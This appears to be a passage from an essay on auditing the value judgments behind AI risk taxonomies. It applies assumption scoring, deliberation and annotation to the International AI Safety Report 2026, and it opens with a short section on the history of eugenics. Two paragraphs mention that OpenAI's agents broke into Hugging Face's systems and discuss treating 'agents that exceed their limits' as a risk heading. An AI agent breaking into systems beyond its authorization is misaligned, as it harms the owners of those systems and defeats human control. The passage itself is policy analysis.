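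Aylward and colleagues used the society's minute book and private letters, and the journal published their findings, which reflect badly on its own co-founder, Fisher. In a 1948 letter supporting the rehabilitation of Otmar von Verschuer, a geneticist with Nazi ties, Fisher wrote that the Nazis had sincerely wished to benefit the German "racial stock". Eugenicists also often adapted their arguments to new discoveries, so the account challenges the comforting idea that better genetics ended eugenics.

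Aylward and colleagues argue that the society is now secure enough to speak publicly against the misuse of genetics and has a responsibility to do so. One of its members, the potato geneticist Redcliffe Salaman, wrote in a letter to *The Times* in September 1930 that geneticists had been unwise to hold themselves aloof.

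## Carrying out a value audit: a worked example

A value audit is a documented check of which value judgments a taxonomy depends on, who made them, and what would change without them. Environmental scientists, risk analysts and critics of machine learning have each published a method for part of this work, and an auditor of AI risks can build on these methods.

### Scoring assumptions

Kloprogge, Van der Sluijs and Petersen (2011), in *A method for the analysis of assumptions in model-based environmental assessments*, look for values in the assumptions behind a calculation. A group lists the assumptions, picks the important ones and scores each on six criteria. *Goals and use*, a guide from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, sets out the criteria with a scale from 0 to 4. A lower score means the analyst's values had more room to affect the choice of assumption.

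| Criterion | Score of 4 | Score of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Situational limits | Shortage of time, money or data hardly affected the choice | Without the shortage, the analyst would have assumed something totally different |
| Plausibility | The assumption is plausible | It is fictive or speculative |
| Choice space | Hardly any alternatives existed | There were ample alternatives |
| Agreement among peers | Many would have assumed the same | Few would have |
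| Agreement among stakeholders | Many would have assumed the same | Few would have |
| Analyst's views and interests | The choice is hardly sensitive to them | The choice is sensitive to them |

The group also scores how much each assumption influences the result, from 4 for a little to 0 for a lot. An assumption that scores low on both measures is a weak link.

An early trial showed that both scores are necessary. *A method for the analysis of assumptions in assessments* (2005), by the same three researchers, describes a workshop on a Dutch estimate of deaths and hospital admissions due to ozone. Five participants scored 14 assumptions on a shorter scale, from 0 to 2. On the six criteria, they gave the lowest average, 0.5, to the assumption that emissions abroad would be the same in two economic scenarios. But they gave it 1.1 for influence, so it wasn't among the weakest links. The weakest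 was the assumption that a single number, the relative risk, accounted for all the uncertainty about ozone's effect on health, which averaged 0.7 on the criteria and 0.2 for influence.

Nobody seems to have published a trial of this method on an AI risk taxonomy. The closest equivalent may be the report card in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), on which assessors record their assumptions about a system, alongside a log of the reasons for each risk estimate. An auditor could score the assumptions on such a card. The scores would be subjective, but AI risk assessments are largely subjective too. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C²AIRA)* (2023) found that AI risk frameworks relied mainly on assessors' own answers to questionnaires and checklists.

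### Combining analysis with deliberation

An auditor can score only the assumptions that somebody has already noticed. To find the others, the auditor needs people who see the problem differently. The US National Research Council's 1996 report *Understanding Risk* recommended that experts and affected people work together from the start. Affected people help decide which harms the experts should analyse, the experts report back, and the discussion raises new questions to analyse. This method works best for definitions and categories, which are hard to change once the calculations have begun.

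An event on AI in San Francisco in November 2024 had a similar structure but different participants. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes how 12 people spent six weeks on a 40-page background paper, which a larger group of over 45 then discussed. Almost everyone worked in AI research, industry or policy. One of their own conclusions was that the communities most affected by AI harms lack ways to take part.

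### Annotating texts for values

Annotation suits a large body of writing by many people, such as the 74 documents in the MIT repository. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, annotated 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences. They read more than 3,500 sentences, marked every quality that a sentence presented as desirable, and found 59 values. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, and none mentioned justice or autonomy.

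Two annotators read 40% of the papers and agreed 87% of the time. That sounds better than it is, because most values are absent from most sentences and annotators can agree on an absence by luck. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If a value appears in one sentence in ten, and two annotators each mark one sentence in ten at random, they will agree on 82% of sentences (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An observed agreement of 87% would then give a kappa of only 0.28. Birhane and colleagues report 0.45 for the values in each paper, which they call moderate. Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), gives 0.61 for the same work, apparently using a different version of the statistic. The broad ranking of values is more reliable than the label on any one sentence.

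Researchers have used annotation to study AI safety papers, though not a risk taxonomy. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used 13 questions to annotate 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They report that 79% of the papers never define or describe "values", and that 91% don't identify whose values they mean. Annotators agreed on those questions 75% and 80% of the time, respectively, so both findings are fairly solid. The finding that 53% of papers treat values as static is much weaker, because annotators agreed on it only 51% of the time. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, but the figures in their table average about 70%. An auditor who uses annotation should publish agreement for each question, as they did, and give less weight to answers with low agreement.

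### An assumption register for the International AI Safety Report

For a single classification, scoring is the most practical of these methods. *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues sorts eight risks into three groups:

- malicious use: crime and AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons;
- malfunctions: unreliable systems and loss of control;
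- systemic risks: effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

An auditor first has to define the result being tested. In this example, the result is which harms get a heading and which of those the classification treats as already happening. The auditor then writes an assumption register, which lists the assumptions with their sources, alternatives and effects.

| Short name | Assumption | Where it appears | Rival assumption | What the rival would change |
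|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier only | Only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities belong on the list | Foreword | Any serious harm from general-purpose AI belongs | Bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm return |
| General-purpose only | Specialised systems don't belong | Statement of scope | Any AI system that does serious harm belongs | Harms from tools such as face recognition enter |
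| Sorted by cause | Harms divide into misuse, malfunction and systemic effects | Chapter headings | Harms should be sorted by victim | The same harms move to new groups |
| No way back | Control is lost only if there is no clear path to regaining it | Definition of loss of control | Control is lost when people can't dependably steer, limit or halt a system | Loss of control counts as having happened |
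| Power left out | Concentration of power needs no heading | Nowhere | It needs one | One heading enters |
| Misuse in four parts | Misuse gets four headings and malfunctions two | Contents page | Each group gets the same number | Some headings merge |

Four of the six entries came from reading the scope and the headings closely. The rival definition of loss of control came from the UN's scientific panel on AI. The entry on power came from a mismatch between a foreword and the headings. In the foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, lists concentration of power among the wider impacts that the 2026 edition reviews, but it does not appear in any of the eight headings.

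### Scoring the register

The scores below are illustrative. They show the method, and a real audit would need several people to supply them.

| Assumption | Limits | Plausibility | Choice | Peers | Stakeholders | Interests | Average | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 0 |
| General-purpose only | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Sorted by cause | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.67 | 3 |
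| No way back | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 1 |
| Power left out | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.83 | 2 |
| Misuse in four parts | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 3 |

"Frontier only" gets 0 for choice because the 2025 edition and the UN panel both chose differently. It gets 1 for interests partly because the UK's AI Security Institute supplied much of the secretariat, and Peter Kyle had removed bias from that institute's list a year earlier. This is a reason to ask questions but isn't evidence of interference. Bengio and colleagues state that the writers had full discretion over the content and narrowed the scope after extensive consultation.

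"No way back" scores 1 for peers because the UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs, uses the wider definition. Stakeholders might also choose differently. Hugging Face was one of 18 companies that reviewed the 2026 edition, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems five months after publication.

Low scores mean more room for values and more influence, so it is easier to turn both around before combining them:

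priority = (4 − average) × (4 − influence)

For "Frontier only", this is (4 − 1.33) × (4 − 0), or 10.7 out of a possible 16.

| Assumption | Room for values | Effect on result | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier only | 2.67 | 4 | 10.7 |
| No way back | 2.50 | 3 | 7.5 |
| General-purpose only | 2.00 | 3 | 6.0 |
| Power left out | 2.17 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Misuse in four parts | 2.00 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Sorted by cause | 1.33 | 1 | 1.3 |

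Multiplying the two scores is a convenience. Kloprogge and colleagues instead plot them on a chart and look for assumptions in the corner they call the "danger zone". They also weight the six criteria equally, which is itself a value judgment. Doubling the weight of stakeholders and interests leaves the top two in place, with priorities of 11.0 and 7.9. Second place is much less secure than first, because if a scorer gave "No way back" 2 for influence instead of 1, its priority would fall to 5.0 and "General-purpose only" would overtake it.

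### Rewriting the classification

Replacing the two highest-priority assumptions with their rivals produces a different list.

| Group | Published headings | Headings under the rival assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Crime and AI-generated content; manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons | The same four |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems; loss of control | Unreliable systems; bias; agents that exceed their limits; permanent loss of control |
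| Systemic risks | Labour market; human autonomy | Labour market; human autonomy; environmental harm; privacy; copyright |

The list grows from eight headings to 13, and the share about malicious use falls from half to under a third. A reader who skims the published contents page could easily conclude that bad actors are the main problem, even though the number of headings doesn't measure danger.

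Splitting the loss of control category has a more practical effect. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that "current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks", which was reasonable under their definition. An official who relied on that sentence in August might have treated the Hugging Face breach as ordinary cybercrime. With a separate heading for agents that exceed their limits, the official could require companies to report such incidents without first deciding whether AI might cause human extinction. The stricter definition is still worth keeping, because an agent that people eventually stop is much less dangerous than one they can't stop.

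The case against "Frontier only" is weaker than its score suggests. Even a team of more than 30 writers can't cover everything well, and leaving broader harms to the UN panel is sensible if the panel covers them. The panel covers the environment, and bias and privacy would probably fit under human rights. Copyright isn't among the domains listed in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), though it might come under "cultural and individual flourishing". An auditor should therefore recommend two modest changes to the next edition: dividing loss of control into two headings, and stating beside each omitted harm which body now covers it.

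### Who should do the scoring

The compilers know best why they made a choice, but they can't easily judge how much their own views affected it. PBL advises them to bring in other analysts and, where possible, stakeholders. Participants in the ozone trial had the most trouble judging the criterion of agreement among stakeholders, because the answer depended on which stakeholders they had in mind, and several suggested inviting some stakeholders.

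The choice of scorers and the procedure they follow can change the outcome. In the 2005 trial, a group working on a different indicator stopped at seven key assumptions while the ozone group kept 14, because the two groups followed different procedures. On its page about the method's strengths and limitations, PBL warns that results may depend on who takes part and who runs the session, and that the method offers no clear way to handle extensive disagreement. For an AI taxonomy, it would be safer to have the compilers, AI safety researchers, AI ethics researchers and people affected by the listed harms score separately in four small groups. If all four groups give an assumption a low score, the choice of scorers is unlikely to be the reason.

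Using a language model to play the stakeholders would be cheaper. In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) had a model invent up to nine stakeholders for each of three AI systems and predict which risks applied to each stakeholder. The simulated stakeholders disagreed on 20 of 30 risks (67%) for a system that blocks suspicious bank transactions, 14 of 25 (56%) for a self-driving vehicle and 10 of 47 (21%) for a medical assistant.

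These figures are likely to overstate real conflict, because a single dissenter is enough to count. If each of nine stakeholders had a 5% chance of flagging a risk at random, at least one would flag it, and so create a "conflict", 37% of the time (1 − 0.95⁹). Also, no real patient has been consulted, however carefully a model imitates one. Simulation could still help an auditor decide whom to invite.

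Public deliberation involves real people, but organisers have to choose between numbers and depth. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The sample was broad, but participants had little chance to talk. Around the Bletchley Park summit that November, the campaign group Connected by Data convened 11 members of the public, who followed events on AI and discussed them together. They called for citizens and affected groups to have a place on a global body for governing AI. Eleven people are too few to represent a country statistically, but they can give reasons for a score that a poll can't provide.

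### When the majority is wrong

The history of eugenics raises a serious objection to relying on the public. Elected legislatures passed the eugenic laws, in Norway almost unanimously. If Virginia had held a citizens' assembly in 1924, its members might well have listened to Harry Laughlin, looked at the cost of the state's institutions and voted for sterilisation. Majority approval of a taxonomy therefore can't show that its values are acceptable.

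A defender of public participation can reply that these majorities excluded the people most affected. Carrie Buck was seventeen and could not vote, and Virginia's constitution barred paupers and people it classed as insane from voting. On this view, the laws are evidence against deliberation that excludes the people being classified, not against deliberation itself.

The reply is right about Buck but doesn't fully answer the objection. People in institutions were a small minority, so a vote would not have saved her. Random selection may not even include anyone from such a minority. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random panel of 100 people will contain nobody from it 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If the panel does include one person from the group, the other 99 can easily ignore them.

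This has three consequences for an audit of AI risks. Organisers should reserve places for the people whom a harm or its remedy would hurt most. For a fraud detector, these include customers whose accounts it has wrongly frozen. Those people should also meet separately before the main session and publish their own scores, so that their views aren't hidden in an average with the majority's. Finally, a vote shouldn't be able to approve certain remedies, such as denying a class of people the right to appeal against a machine's decision. The panel may still decide that fraud deserves more attention than bias.

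Affected people shouldn't get a veto over the whole list. They disagree with one another, organisers can choose people likely to agree with them, and AI developers are affected too, since safeguards cost them money. Some of those with most at stake, such as young children and future generations, can't take part. A random sample of adults also has a stronger claim to speak on extinction than on hiring bias, since extinction would kill all of them.

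### How audits fail

Probably the most common failure is that the compilers publish a candid register of their assumptions, but the next edition has the same headings in the same order. Charles Davenport's concession about environment and crime made similarly little difference to his work. To prevent this, the compilers should agree on a threshold before anyone scores the assumptions. For example, they could set a fixed date by which they must revise any assumption with a priority above 7, test it against its rival or defend it in writing.

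An organisation can also choose auditors who think as it does. Signs of this are familiar names in every round and scores that closely match the compilers' own. Somebody else should appoint the auditors, on terms that meet the conditions for any outside review. The auditors should score before seeing what the compilers wrote.

Averages can hide disagreement. If five people all score an assumption 2, the average is 2, but it is also 2 if they score it 0, 0, 2, 4 and 4. An average across criteria can also hide a low score on one of them. In the ozone trial, one assumption averaged 1.4 out of 2, although all five participants had given it 0 on one criterion. For each assumption, Kloprogge and colleagues drew a diagram with the gap between the lowest and highest scores coloured amber. Publishing the full range of scores shows the same thing, and a wide range is a reason to present the classification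 both ways.

Audits take time, and people who would rather not deal with a risk can always ask for another round. This matters for AI because, as the UN panel warned, clear evidence may arrive too late for anyone to act on it. An audit that holds up testing and keeps missing its deadline has become an obstacle. Work should continue under the existing taxonomy while the audit runs, and the audit should be small. Six assumptions with seven scores each come to 42 scores per person, or about two hours at three minutes a score. The ozone group tried to cover 14 assumptions and had time to discuss only half.

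Finally, opponents of a list can use an audit as a political weapon. A minister who wants to drop bias from it could commission an audit, find that "unfair" is value-laden and present this as a discovery, without mentioning that "serious crime" is value-laden too. The sign is that only one side's list gets audited, or only its worst scores reach the press. The remedy is to have the same people score the proposed replacement on the same sheet, and to publish both sets of scores in full.

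### A one-page checklist

1. State which taxonomy you are auditing, which decision depends on it, and what would count as a change in the result.
2. Underline the words that need a standard, such as "serious", "potential" or "intelligence", and try a rival reading of each.
3. Compare the categories with a list from another research tradition. For each missing harm, name the body that covers it and the powers it has.
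4. Recalculate any ranking with different weights, and find the break-even points. Look for people whose interests count for nothing.
5. If a premise has a disreputable origin, check whether the argument still uses it before you object to it.
6. Record who paid for the research, who compiled the list, and what they stood to gain.
7. Check whether outsiders can see the evidence, and whether anyone can act on what they find.
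8. Write an assumption register of about six entries, each with its source, a rival and an effect.
9. Agree on a deadline, and on the score that will oblige the compilers to respond.
10. Have separate groups score the register, including people whom the harms and the remedies affect.
11. Rule out remedies that would violate anyone's basic rights, whatever the scores.
12. Publish the range of scores as well as the averages.
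13. Rewrite the taxonomy under the rivals of the two assumptions with the highest priority, and show both versions.
14. Score the alternative that critics prefer in the same way.
15. Return when the next edition appears, and record what changed.
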